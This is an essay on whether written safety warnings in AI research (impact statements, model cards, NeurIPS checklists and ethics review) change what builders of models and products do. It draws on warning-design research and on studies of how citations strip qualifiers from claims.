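# Do written safety warnings in research papers change what builders do?

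## The path from a written warning to a builder's decision

Artificial intelligence researchers often publish warnings with their results. Some warnings describe how people could misuse a method, and others list jobs for which a model is unfit. Some conferences have required such warnings in submissions. The warnings matter most for builders, the people who turn published research, data or models into another model, a tool or a product. Most builders never meet the researchers whose work they use, so the researchers' concerns have to reach them in writing, and builders are usually free to ignore them.

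CLIP, for example, is a model that OpenAI developed in 2021 to match images with descriptions in words. It has a model card, a document that describes a model's training, performance, intended uses and limits. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP declares every deployed use out of scope, commercial or not, and advises against even image search in a closed setting without thorough testing. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, counted 6,420,782 downloads of one version in a single month of 2026. If one of those downloads came from a programmer who needs a search box for a shop's photographs by Friday, would the card change what the programmer does?

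### Kinds of caveat and their readers

A caveat here means any written warning by authors about the hazards, limits or unsuitable uses of their work. Authors put caveats in different places and hope to reach different readers with them.

An impact statement is the part of a paper that discusses the work's possible social consequences. Its first readers are reviewers, often because the venue required the statement. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) describe a much wider audience: researchers who could look for remedies, policymakers who could act sooner, companies, and a public that could put pressure on those companies. In a limitations section, by contrast, authors state where a method fails or where the evidence for it is weak, chiefly for other researchers who might rely on the result.

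Out-of-scope notices are addressed directly to builders. They list uses that the authors say a model or dataset is not meant for, and they usually appear in a model card or in a datasheet, the equivalent document for a dataset. Licence restrictions are also addressed to builders, but they have more force. A behavioural-use licence lets people reuse the work except for named purposes, such as surveillance, and the owner can in principle take a violator to court. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache-2.0, allows almost any use as long as the copyright and licence notices stay attached. Authors can combine an out-of-scope notice with a permissive licence, in which case they are asking builders to avoid uses that their own licence allows.

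### Five stages and a worked example

People who study labels on ladders and medicine bottles have long treated a warning as a chain of events. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, describe a model that runs from a source, through a channel, to a receiver. The receiver must notice the warning, understand it, believe it, feel moved to comply and then act. Caveats in research have further to go, because they pass through reviewers, later authors and hosting sites on the way. For them the chain has roughly these stages:

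1. The authors write the caveat with real content, naming a hazard or an unsuitable use that is specific to their work.
2. It comes through peer review without reviewers or authors cutting it or softening it into nothing.
3. Somebody outside the review process reads it.
4. It survives citation and copying. Later authors who summarise the work mention it, and people who make a derivative (a dataset or model made from an earlier one, for example by further training) carry it over.
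5. It alters a decision. A builder drops a use, adds a test or picks another model.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 caveats enter a five-stage path, and each stage keeps 60% of those that reach it. After the first stage 600 remain, then 360, 216 and 130, and about 78 end in a changed decision. The surviving share is the product of the pass rates, here 0.6⁵, or about 8%, even though no single stage loses more than 40% of the caveats that reach it. Improving one stage raises the total only in proportion, so lifting a single pass rate from 60% to 90% raises the total from about 8% to about 12%. Lifting all five to 80% would raise it to about 33%.

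Nobody has measured those five rates for AI research, but something similar has been measured in medicine. Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011), in *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, reviewed 11 studies of 29 recommendations to doctors. They tracked whether doctors were aware of each recommendation, agreed with it, adopted it and adhered to it. They found losses at every step, and median adherence was 34%. If the losses were equal, about 76% would pass each step. Doctors are probably a favourable case, since they train for years and are expected to follow such guidance, so the 60% in the example, though made up, is not wildly pessimistic.

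### Where the arithmetic misleads

A caveat that passes one stage is probably more likely than others to pass the next, which multiplying the rates ignores. A precise warning ("accuracy falls by half on photographs taken at night") is easier for a reviewer to defend, for a reader to remember and for a builder to act on than a remark that all technology carries risks. Suppose that half of all caveats are precise and pass each stage 90% of the time, while the vague half pass 30% of the time. The average pass rate is still 60%, but nearly 30% of the caveats now get through every stage, and almost all of those are precise. With these made-up numbers, what a caveat says matters far more than how many caveats there are.

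Because the stages depend on each other, improving one can also weaken another. According to Wogalter and colleagues, the more often people meet a warning, the less likely they are to notice it the next time. A conference that persuades every author to write something improves the first stage but may damage the third, if readers learn to skip a section that usually has little substance. Warnings also work best close to the hazard in time and space. In one experiment that the same review reports, 98% of participants noticed a warning fixed to the filing cabinet they were handling. An impact statement near the end of a paper is far from the moment of use, and a builder can load CLIP by name with two lines of code without ever opening its model card.

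Some safety measures do not depend on builders reading or heeding a warning. In its *Hierarchy of Controls*, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) ranks ways of protecting workers. It places removing a hazard, replacing it or building a barrier above training, work rules and protective equipment, because the higher measures work without much human interaction while the lower ones need constant effort from workers and supervisors. A written caveat is like the lower measures because it depends on what the reader does. OpenAI used both kinds of measure with CLIP. It asked people not to deploy the model, which a builder can disregard, and it declined to release the training dataset, which prevents builders from training on that data even if they have never read the warning.

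One binding control of this kind can therefore do what five fragile stages cannot, but only for the material it covers. Someone determined enough can collect similar images elsewhere. Gated access, which limits release to people who identify themselves, apply or accept terms, is less binding because it controls who gets the material but not what they do with it afterwards. Licence restrictions bind only if an owner notices the breach and is willing to pursue it.

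### Why conferences began to ask for statements

The practice of demanding impact statements in AI grew out of a 2018 proposal by members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021) is a later posting of the text. They complained that computer scientists advertised the benefits of their work and left out the harms, and compared this to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of treatments but not the side effects. They proposed a small change to peer review, in which reviewers would require every paper and grant proposal to consider all reasonable broader impacts, negative as well as positive, and to support the claims with references.

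They suggested a generous first test of what counted as "reasonable": authors should address any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage. A paper that hid its likely harms could be rejected for misrepresenting its impact, but they thought one that admitted to doing more harm than good should still be published. Colleagues should, however, weigh a habit of choosing such projects when deciding on jobs and promotion. They were harsher on grant proposals, since taxpayers have no reason to fund work that will hurt them.

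Two years later the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, took up the idea. Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020), who organised a workshop at that year's meeting, traced the change in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* to growing concern about harmful research, including research that NeurIPS had published. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to discuss the ethical aspects of their work and its future effects on society, good and bad. It also made it possible to reject a paper on ethical grounds, for instance if the paper's main purpose was to cause injury.

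The conference put little pressure on authors over the statement itself. In answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) referred them to the proposal by Hecht and colleagues for guidance, but promised that no paper would be rejected solely because of its impact section. Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the section did not apply, and the organisers gave everyone else partial sentences to complete. A separate ethics review, in which specialists assessed submissions that ordinary reviewers had flagged, could block a paper. So the conference adopted the section recommended in the 2018 proposal but dropped much of the pressure meant to make authors take it seriously. "The norms around the societal consequences statements are not yet well established," the computer scientist Michael Littman said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal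 impact and financial conflicts*, and he expected them to form over the next several conferences. In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist.

### Whose conduct is supposed to change

Much disagreement about whether statements "work" comes from running together their effects on the author's own project, on other researchers and on deployed products.

Hecht and colleagues mainly wanted to influence authors. They hoped that a researcher who had to write about low pay on crowdwork platforms, where companies farm out small online tasks, would design a platform that prevented it. But Prunkl and colleagues point out that a project is finished by the time its authors submit a paper, whereas funders and institutional review boards (the committees that approve research on human subjects) step in much earlier. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly says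 that computer scientists tend to think about bad outcomes only after a venue asks, when it is too late to change course. Hecht expects the effect to fall on the next project. In Quartz's *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics*, he argued that having to present harmful work "over and over again" would affect people's decisions. That is plausible, but only if the author stands to lose something, and an author loses little from a statement that cannot get a paper rejected.

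Other researchers might respond by working on remedies. The 2018 proposal encouraged authors to list the technical advances and policies that could offset the harm they described. Such a list would give colleagues problems to work on and a paper to cite when justifying that work.

Companies can release products without peer review, so Hecht and colleagues asked technology journalists to press firms about the downsides of what they sell. They did not claim that builders would read a paper's impact section and reconsider. A requirement to write one could therefore achieve what its sponsors intended without changing what builders do. It could also lead an author to abandon a dangerous project, and because there would be no paper, anyone counting impact statements would miss the best result the policy could have had.

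### Compliance, effect and the trouble with proxies

A required statement has an effect only if somebody acts differently because of it. Compliance means only that the statement exists, which is easy to count. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, gathered the impact statements from all 1,898 papers in the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings and classed about a tenth as opting out, which the rules allowed.

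*Achieving Directional-Stationarity from a Single Random Direction Step* (2026), a paper on optimisation theory, answers "N/A" to the societal impacts question in its NeurIPS checklist and offers to add a discussion "if required by venue policy". That answer is reasonable for work so far from any application, and it satisfies the checklist, but it gives a builder nothing to use. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of one subfield, includes the broader complaint that the NeurIPS checklist teaches researchers to regard ethics as bureaucracy and never reaches the papers' readers. The claim about readers is a little too strong, since the public version of the optimisation paper includes its checklist, but a reader would have to look for it.

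A warning's effect is much harder to observe. People tend to use numbers that are easy to get, especially download counts, but these don't reliably show whether builders are using a model in spite of its card. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that every request for certain files, such as a model's configuration file, counts as a download, even if it fetches no content. The totals are not deduplicated by user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, so a test server that checks the file every hour could add some 700 downloads a month. Counts can also understate use, because one download may end up in a product with millions of users and some builders get the model elsewhere. The chipmaker Qualcomm, for example, offers a smaller version of CLIP in its catalogue. The entry, *OpenAI-Clip*, lists image search among its "Applicable Scenarios". Above all, download counts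 don't show why people downloaded a model, and they include downloads by academic researchers, the readers OpenAI had in mind.

Citations and licence labels have similar gaps. A citation is evidence that later authors knew of a paper, but not that they read its caveats or followed them. A restrictive licence label records what the owner permits, not what the builder did, and it may disappear through licence drift, the loss or loosening of terms as people copy work and build on it.

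Wogalter and colleagues hold that the proper test of a warning is whether people comply with it in real surroundings, but they concede that cost and risk usually prevent such a test. When they wrote, very few warnings in everyday use had been evaluated at all. Researchers instead measure whether people notice a warning, recall it or say they would obey it. For builders, good evidence would be an experiment in which some receive a caveat and others do not, or a record of a team changing a design and citing the warning as the reason. The effect of a warning could also be harmful. Prunkl and colleagues list a false sense of security as one danger, where a statement understates or omits a risk and its readers feel safer than they should.

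## What authors write when a statement is required, and what review changes

Researchers can study how authors write caveats and how peer reviewers handle them more easily than anything that happens later, because conferences publish the papers and some of the reviews. They have read hundreds of impact statements and asked authors how they wrote them. These studies show how much information authors gave builders that they could use, but not what builders did.

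### From a required section to a checklist

NeurIPS has reworded its question to authors several times. The section it required in 2020 did not count towards the page limit. Ashurst and colleagues report that the next year's chairs concluded, partly from a survey of authors, that people wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed impacts. The chairs replaced the section with a checklist that asked about negative impacts, and any discussion of them now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, but authors could use it for anything, including another experiment.

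Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who worked on two studies of the statements, reports in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* that by 2023 the question began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". The recent wording covers positive as well as negative impacts again. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) prints it in full with the team's answers. Authors choose yes, no or N/A and give a reason. The organisers ask them to consider harms from a system that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results and from misuse. What authors should mention depends on how directly the work could lead to harm, so someone who makes generated images more realistic might mention deepfakes, but the inventor of a generic method for training networks need not. This saves theorists from making up far-fetched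 scenarios, but it also excuses people who invent general-purpose methods, which builders can use in the most ways.

A paper that answers "N/A" on broader impacts can still contain useful caveats. Dening and colleagues compared methods for predicting the time until an event such as a death. They answered "N/A" on the grounds that a benchmark has no direct link to harm. But they found that a standard test of whether a model's probabilities can be trusted may pass bad models when the data include many people whose outcome nobody observed. Anyone building a hospital tool would want to know that, and would have to find it in the results.

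Another checklist item concerns the authors' own conduct as builders. They must say whether they have respected the licences and terms of the data, code and models they used. Dening and colleagues answered yes, on the grounds that "any use of code libraries or datasets is properly cited". They may well have kept to the terms too, but citing a dataset doesn't show that they obeyed its licence, and a hurried reviewer could easily miss the difference.

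The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading venue, still requires a statement but provides a standard one, in which authors state that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors may use it word for word if the impacts of their work are well established in the field. The organisers warn that the statement will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review.

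In *Tool-Genesis*, a preprint about AI agents that write their own software tools, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) left the organisers' instructions to authors, including the sample sentence, under the heading "Impact Statement". This is a single slip in a preprint, and they may have corrected it since, but a check that only looked for the section would have passed it.

The main studies of what authors write cover NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021, so they don't show how many ICML papers use the ready-made sentence. Counting them would be easy because the wording is fixed and a program could search for it. A high count would be awkward for ICML but would not by itself prove neglect, because the sentence is true of some papers.

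### What authors wrote in 2020

The fullest evidence comes from the year the section was compulsory. Ashurst and colleagues found that the statements had a median length of 138 words. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had joined mainly to do that analysis.

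Ashurst and colleagues read all 361 statements of 60 words or fewer to find the authors who had opted out. Authors opted out in about a quarter of papers in both theory and optimisation, against 2% in applications, which is roughly what one would hope for. The lengths are less reassuring, because statements in computer vision, the field behind face recognition, averaged 166 words, slightly below the mean for all papers. Statements in language processing averaged 223 words, even without the GPT-3 paper.

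The statements also leaned positive, with synonyms for "positive" appearing 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. Only 37% of statements contained any synonym for "limitation". This measure is crude, as Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge, since an author can praise a medical use or describe a harm without using any of the listed words.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read statements in random order and grouped their contents into themes, stopping at 300 when new statements were adding little. The most common theme was efficiency, which appeared in 30% of statements, ahead of bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Effects on jobs appeared in 6%. Efficiency is mostly a technical merit, and authors often treated it as a benefit without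 saying who would benefit.

Some authors mentioned no harms. Others wrote mostly about benefits and ended with a brief caveat. One team noted that any reinforcement learning method (one that learns by trial and error) could have military uses and that theirs was "no exception", which gives a builder nothing to act on. Two other statements in the sample were more useful. One team warned that a data entry mistake could lead its planning system for community health workers to recommend the wrong action, so a builder could add a check to the input form. Another warned that genetic risk scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry, because most of the underlying studies recruited them, so a builder could test the score on patients of other ancestries.

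Precise caveats seem likely to be passed on more often than vague ones, so it would help to know how many of the 300 statements were as precise as these two. Nanayakkara and colleagues report that the statements ranged from specific to very general, but not how many were of each kind. They found that 64% mentioned who might be affected, though sometimes only by naming a field such as healthcare.

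### What they wrote when they could leave it out

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues repeated the exercise for 2021, when statements were no longer required. Their program searched the accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. To check what it had missed, they read 12 of the other 1,566 papers and found no discussion in any of them. With so small a sample, they would still have found none about 7% of the time if the program had missed a discussion in a fifth of those papers. Even then, the true share would be only 46%, compared with the 90% of papers that offered at least some discussion under the compulsory rule.

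So the requirement plainly changed whether authors wrote something. Authors who chose to write a discussion in 2021 wrote slightly less than those required to in 2020. The median discussion in the body of a paper was 113 words, compared with 136 the year before by Liu and colleagues' figures. One might have expected longer discussions in 2021, since the least interested authors no longer wrote them. The decrease may be partly because discussions now had to compete for space.

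Liu and colleagues then read a random 231 of these discussions closely, looking at whether authors seemed to think they had any control over the harms they described. Often they didn't. In 14% of the discussions authors attributed harm to malicious users. In 18% they traced it to people applying the work outside its proper setting, and one team wrote that others could use its video method for purposes "beyond our control". Many also passed the job of dealing with harm to somebody else:

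- Some left it to practitioners, whom they told to take "care" or "caution" with little further guidance.
- Some pointed to their whole subfield. One team wrote that clustering methods (which sort data into groups) have known problems with fairness and privacy, and that its own work added no new ones.
- Others left the matter to future research.

Only 11% of the papers proposed a way to reduce a harm they had named, and five papers, about 2%, had put one into practice. In one of the five, the authors were worried about the environmental harm of training large models and had designed an approximation that needs much less computation. More than a third of the discussions dwelt on benefits, although the organisers had asked about harms.

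The inventor of a method for cleaning up noisy images doesn't know whether a builder will use it on holiday photos or X-rays, but the builder does. So authors can reasonably pass responsibility to builders if they also pass on information builders can use. One team in the sample did so, warning that its method assumed certain kinds of noise and might fail on others. A warning to "use with caution" leaves builders to work out the risks themselves. Liu and colleagues also worry that authors who keep writing that harms are beyond their control will come to believe it, which is plausible but untested.

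### What authors said about the exercise

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact*, surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. Among those who had submitted, more than 75% believed that the statements did not affect the decision on their paper, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge them. A large majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. About one in six had asked anyone outside their team for help.

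Fifty people is a tiny sample for a conference with more than 9,000 submissions, so the percentages could be well off. But the answers fit the rules, since authors spent little time on a statement that could not get their paper rejected. More encouragingly, some respondents who supported the requirement said that thinking the question through had been the most valuable part.

### How ethics review works

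Ethics review brings in a second reader who has a reason to look for trouble. In the 2021 version, which Liu and colleagues describe, it went as follows:

1. An ordinary reviewer flags a paper, choosing from a list of concerns and adding reasons if they wish.
2. Ethics reviewers read the paper and recommend changes.
3. The authors, who have already seen their technical scores, may reply.
4. The area chair, who oversees a group of papers, weighs both sets of reviews and decides. Serious cases go up to the conference's chairs.
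5. In rare cases the chair accepts a paper on condition that the authors make the changes.

The last of these steps is the only one in which anyone checks that the authors did what the ethics reviewers asked. The process also depends on ordinary reviewers first noticing a problem, and then on enough specialists agreeing to help. For the 2022 conference, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues invited 328 people to serve as ethics reviewers, and 128 agreed (*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, 2022).

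In 2020 the NeurIPS chairs sent a paper to ethics review only if someone had flagged it and its technical reviews were strong, which left 13. They rejected four papers and accepted seven conditionally, according to their account quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021). In 2021 NeurIPS sent far more papers to ethics review and rejected one. NeurIPS reports that it rejected two papers in 2022, gave their authors guidance and invited them to resubmit.

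The North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL), which runs a conference on language processing, tried something similar in 2021. Its ethics chairs say they handled 143 of the main track's papers. Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021) report in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* that seven papers were conditionally accepted and one of those was later rejected.

| Conference | Submissions | Sent to ethics review | Rejected on ethical grounds |
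|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | over 9,000 | 13 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 2 |
| NAACL 2021 | 1,797 | 143 | 1 |

NeurIPS had seven such rejections in roughly 29,000 submissions over three years. In 2023, reviewers flagged another 502 papers, or 3.8% of the total, according to NeurIPS (2023). An author's chance of having a paper rejected this way is therefore close to zero, so the threat is unlikely to make anyone write a better caveat.

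NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) gives the main aim of ethics review as critical feedback that authors can incorporate into the paper, and reserves rejection for gross violations. By that standard, the effect of review should be measured by counting changes to papers rather than rejections.

### What reviewers asked for and what authors changed

In 2020 the chairs told some conditionally accepted authors to rewrite their impact sections with a clearer account of the risks. They told others to remove problematic datasets from their work, which is a much bigger change because it affects what the authors built.

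Ethics review is also much rarer. Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. In 64 of them the reviewer recommended adding material, and in six, removing some. About half asked the authors to identify or discuss a problem, and about a quarter asked them to help reduce it. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and every time they were open to at least some of the suggestions. However, Liu and colleagues recorded only willingness, which the authors expressed to people with a say in whether the paper was accepted. The sample is also favourable, because the ethics reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected for various reasons, remain private and probably include the worst cases.

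That year, an ethics reviewer objected to a team's experiments on 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures that its creators had retracted. The team agreed to replace the dataset and explained that they had used it "simply because" an earlier paper had. They were builders working with somebody else's data, and the retraction had apparently not stopped them. They changed course when someone with some say in the decision on their paper raised the problem with them directly.

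Another team told its ethics reviewers that it actively did not want anyone to use its model in production. The caveat is useful and resembles the one OpenAI attached to CLIP, but a builder who downloads a model is unlikely to look for its review discussion.

In 14 of the 96 reviews, reviewers described the problem as one shared by a whole subfield, an argument that authors also use, and some took this as a reason to accept the paper. One wrote that established datasets were in question and that the issue should not fall on "a single set of authors". It does seem harsh to punish one team for what everybody does, but if every reviewer reasons this way, no paper will ever be the right place to deal with a shared problem, and the next team will cite this paper as precedent.

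A committee can also write the caveat itself. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 paper on internet censorship at SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks. The researchers had used thousands of people's browsers, without their knowledge, to test which websites the browsers could reach. After long debate, the committee published the paper with a statement about the ethical problem at the top, where readers were more likely to notice it than they would a checklist at the back.

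Some venues are stricter about limitations than about harms. In the *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, the organisers of ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for language-processing conferences, complain that reviewers wrongly flag many papers for lacking an ethics section, which is optional. At some conferences, a paper can be rejected without review for lacking a limitations section. Requiring limitations may serve builders better, since authors know more about where their method fails than about how society will use it.

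### Review before the money arrives

All of this happens after the research is finished. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe a review they set up at Stanford University that takes place before a grant is released, when researchers have not yet settled on their data and models. In a statement, applicants identify the risks their project poses to society and, according to Srikumar (2022) in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, explain how the research design will reduce them. A panel discusses the statement with the applicants, who receive the money only after this process is complete.

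The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who later answered questions about the process, 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. No conference has a comparable figure. However, the 58% is based entirely on participants' own reports, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new dataset to a reworded paragraph. Researchers also have some reason to praise a process that their funding depends on. In a stronger test, outsiders would compare each finished project with its proposal and with similar projects that no panel had seen.

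Asking about risks early is not enough. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British pilot in which applicants for nanoscience grants had to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their work. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some said in interviews that they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other fields. Stanford's applicants had a panel to talk to, and I suspect this matters at least as much as being asked early, but we can't separate the two effects in either scheme.

 

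### Ritual or training?

Hullman suspects that writing an impact statement feels "religious" to many authors. Critics can already point to two-word statements, an approved sentence for authors with nothing to add, and respondents who thought nobody was counting. Prunkl and colleagues had warned that a separate section could reduce ethics to box-ticking. They also note that the UK's research funder dropped a similar requirement, "Pathways to Impact", because it wanted applicants to make impact part of the project itself.

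Defenders reply that even a dull exercise trains people to think about consequences. Some authors did say that they valued the thinking, and a few statements show real effort. But to test whether the exercise changes habits, researchers would have to follow authors into their next projects and see whether they chose differently. Neither the studies of statements nor the survey of authors did this.

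A second defence, that a requirement gives reviewers grounds to object, has better support. In 2021 one ethics reviewer told a team that it had largely ignored negative implications, even though the call for papers asked for a discussion of them. The team disputed this, then promised to expand its discussion to cover social robotics and surveillance. Without the request in the call for papers, the reviewer could have offered only a personal opinion. Few papers benefit, though, because reviewers flag only about one in 25.

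Hullman proposes moving the discussion into the related work section and having authors cite existing criticism of their kind of technology. Machine learning researchers have little training in predicting social effects, but they know how to find and summarise papers, and they already expect trouble if they leave out an important one. A commenter under the post objected that authors would cite the same few critical papers at the deadline, whatever their quality, and that empty statements at least only wasted time. This objection seems right for a rule that covers everyone, but it is weaker if only papers with a direct path to harm must comply.

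The same commenter suggested letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit the statement and checking a year later whether their effects on society were any worse. Random assignment is the right idea because it would remove the differences between authors who care and authors who don't. But most papers have no visible effect on society within a year, so the comparison would almost certainly show no difference even if statements did some good. A more practical study would compare things that authors control, such as whether they tested for a harm or restricted the release of a model.

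### Making authors defend the benefits they claim

Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, focus more on the benefits that authors advertise than on the harms they leave out. For instance, researchers have described face recognition as a convenient way to identify people, based on benchmark scores. Kou and colleagues contrast such claims with the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition error. They want authors to state their social claims openly and defend them with evidence, as they would a claim about accuracy. To help, they propose a collection of common claims with examples of good support for each, and diagrams that link every claim in a paper to its evidence.

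They expect three objections, one of which is that social questions are not a computer scientist's job. They answer that there is a middle ground between doing everything and doing nothing, and point to the AIDS activists of the 1980s, who challenged the way researchers designed drug trials. Scientists gained another valid method as a result. The example shows that outside pressure can improve research, but those activists were organised and knew exactly which trials affected them, while people whom a face recognition system misidentifies rarely know which paper the system came from.

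Another objection is that authors could delete their social claims. Kou and colleagues think this would achieve little, because reviewers, funders and the public would assume the work was useful anyway. They are probably right about funders, but deletion would still help builders somewhat, since a team choosing between methods would have one less unsupported promise to rely on.

The last objection is that the task is too hard and should fall to practitioners, as many researchers who wrote impact statements had already decided. Kou and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to trace a particular claim to a particular harm, and they leave that to later work. They also have not tried their scheme at a conference. The scheme is attractive because reviewers would demand evidence, which they already do, whereas with an impact statement they have to judge a prediction.

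Many authors would have no evidence from real use when they publish, so they would have to narrow the claim, for example from "improves diagnosis" to "scores higher on these four sets of scans". A team writing hospital software could act on the narrower claim by checking whether its own scans resemble those four sets.

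## What happens to warnings when papers are cited and summarised

Builders often choose a method without reading the paper that introduced it. They may know it from a sentence in someone else's paper, or from a chatbot's summary of the abstract. A warning in the original paper then reaches them only if the later paper or summary repeats it. Sociologists and medical researchers have done most of the research on what gets repeated, and they have mainly studied qualifiers on scientific claims, such as "may" or "in this sample", rather than warnings about harm.

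### How claims lose their qualifiers

In the 1970s the French philosopher Bruno Latour spent two years in a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, watching its scientists as an anthropologist might watch a village. Latour and Woolgar (1979), in *Laboratory Life*, sorted the statements he met there by how much they resembled facts:

1. A conjecture, usually at the end of a paper or in private conversation.
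2. A claim with a comment on how good the evidence is.
3. A claim with its origin attached, such as "The structure of GH.RH was reported to be X."
4. A plain assertion of the kind found in textbooks: "The structure of GH.RH is X."
5. Something so familiar that nobody bothers to write it down.

Scientists try to move their own claims down this list by persuading colleagues to drop the qualifiers, and they can move a rival's claim back up by adding some. When one scientist in the laboratory described a test, a colleague objected that it might simply be measuring melatonin. The first scientist questioned the melatonin data in reply.

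Latour and Woolgar tracked citations to one of the laboratory's papers, which reported that a synthetic substance inhibited a hormone in rats as effectively as the natural substance did. Fifty-three papers had cited it by 1977. Thirty-one of them appear only to have stated its conclusion as fact in their introductions. Four added new data that confirmed it, and one questioned a test behind one of the figures.

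A fact can also be built into a piece of equipment, whose users rely on it without thinking about the earlier dispute over it. A trained model is equipment of this kind. A programmer who loads CLIP depends on the findings behind it but never has to restate them, and so never writes a sentence that could include a qualifier. If Latour and Woolgar are right, builders will see least of a method's limits when the method has been most successful, which is also when most people are using it.

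One reason for caution is that, as Latour and Woolgar point out, a reference can make a claim look stronger or more tentative, and most statements never become accepted facts. Another is that they studied qualifiers that bear on whether a claim is true. A careful author who cites a result might keep a qualifier like "accuracy falls at night". But "someone could use this to follow people around" was never part of the result, so even an author who repeats the result perfectly will probably leave it out. Warnings about misuse might therefore disappear the first time a paper is cited, while limitations might be lost gradually over several rounds of citation.

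### Users who are surer than the makers

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed a related idea while studying the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) and a later chapter, *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he described how uncertainty about a technology changes with distance from the people who make it. The makers are quite uncertain because they have seen the failures and the judgement calls. People who use the technology or are committed to it, but did not help produce the evidence, are much less uncertain. Outsiders who distrust it or favour a rival technology are very uncertain. The trough is the dip at the middle group on a graph of uncertainty against distance.

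Most builders would belong in the trough too, since they know a model well enough to depend on it but weren't present when it failed in testing. This matters for caveats because a builder who picks up last week's paper may be overconfident from the first day. In Latour and Woolgar's account, confidence grows as a claim gets repeated, so the same builder should still be wary.

In 2005 Myanna Lahsen challenged MacKenzie's idea after interviewing climate modellers and observing them at work. She found it hard to separate makers from users, since several groups contribute to a climate model, and modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their own model's faults. The same objection applies to AI. A builder who trains a model further is partly its maker, and a hospital that runs it on its own scans may find errors that its makers lacked the data to see. Builders therefore aren't necessarily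 naive, but a team that only loads the model and checks that the demonstration works fits MacKenzie's description well.

A fairly simple study could test the two accounts. A researcher could ask authors, builders and sceptical outsiders to guess a model's error rate on new data, then measure the actual rate. If the trough exists, builders should give the lowest guesses and the narrowest ranges. If guesses fall mainly as methods get older, Latour and Woolgar have the better explanation.

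### How a claim about muscle disease hardened

The neurologist Greenberg (2009) examined this process in much more detail in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*. Greenberg chose the belief that, in the muscle disease inclusion body myositis, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages them.

He searched a medical database for every English-language paper that might discuss the claim. Of the 766 papers he found, 242 did. He extracted each statement about the claim and the citations given to support that statement, then classed the citations as supportive, neutral or critical. A second researcher checked 17% of the papers. He mapped the papers as points in a network, with 675 citations as arrows between them.

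Ten of the papers contained the relevant experimental data. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or refuted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28. The other seven patients had five affected fibres or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres.

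Later authors cited the four supportive papers about 50 times each and the six critical ones about twice each, so the supportive papers received 94% of the citations. No one had rebutted the critical data, and most authors didn't mention them. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones. One of these two was never cited again by the laboratory's members, although they cited other experimental papers on the subject 104 times.

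Greenberg also found authors changing what a paper had reported. One study had found no sign of the protein in three of five patients, and a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Another paper suggested that protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later one cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come first. Of 37 citations given for this point about timing, nine were to papers that didn't discuss timing.

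Review articles were a major reason readers missed the critical papers. Of all possible citation chains in the network, 95% pass through four reviews by the same research group. A doctor who read only the latest review would have been unlikely to learn that the critical papers existed.

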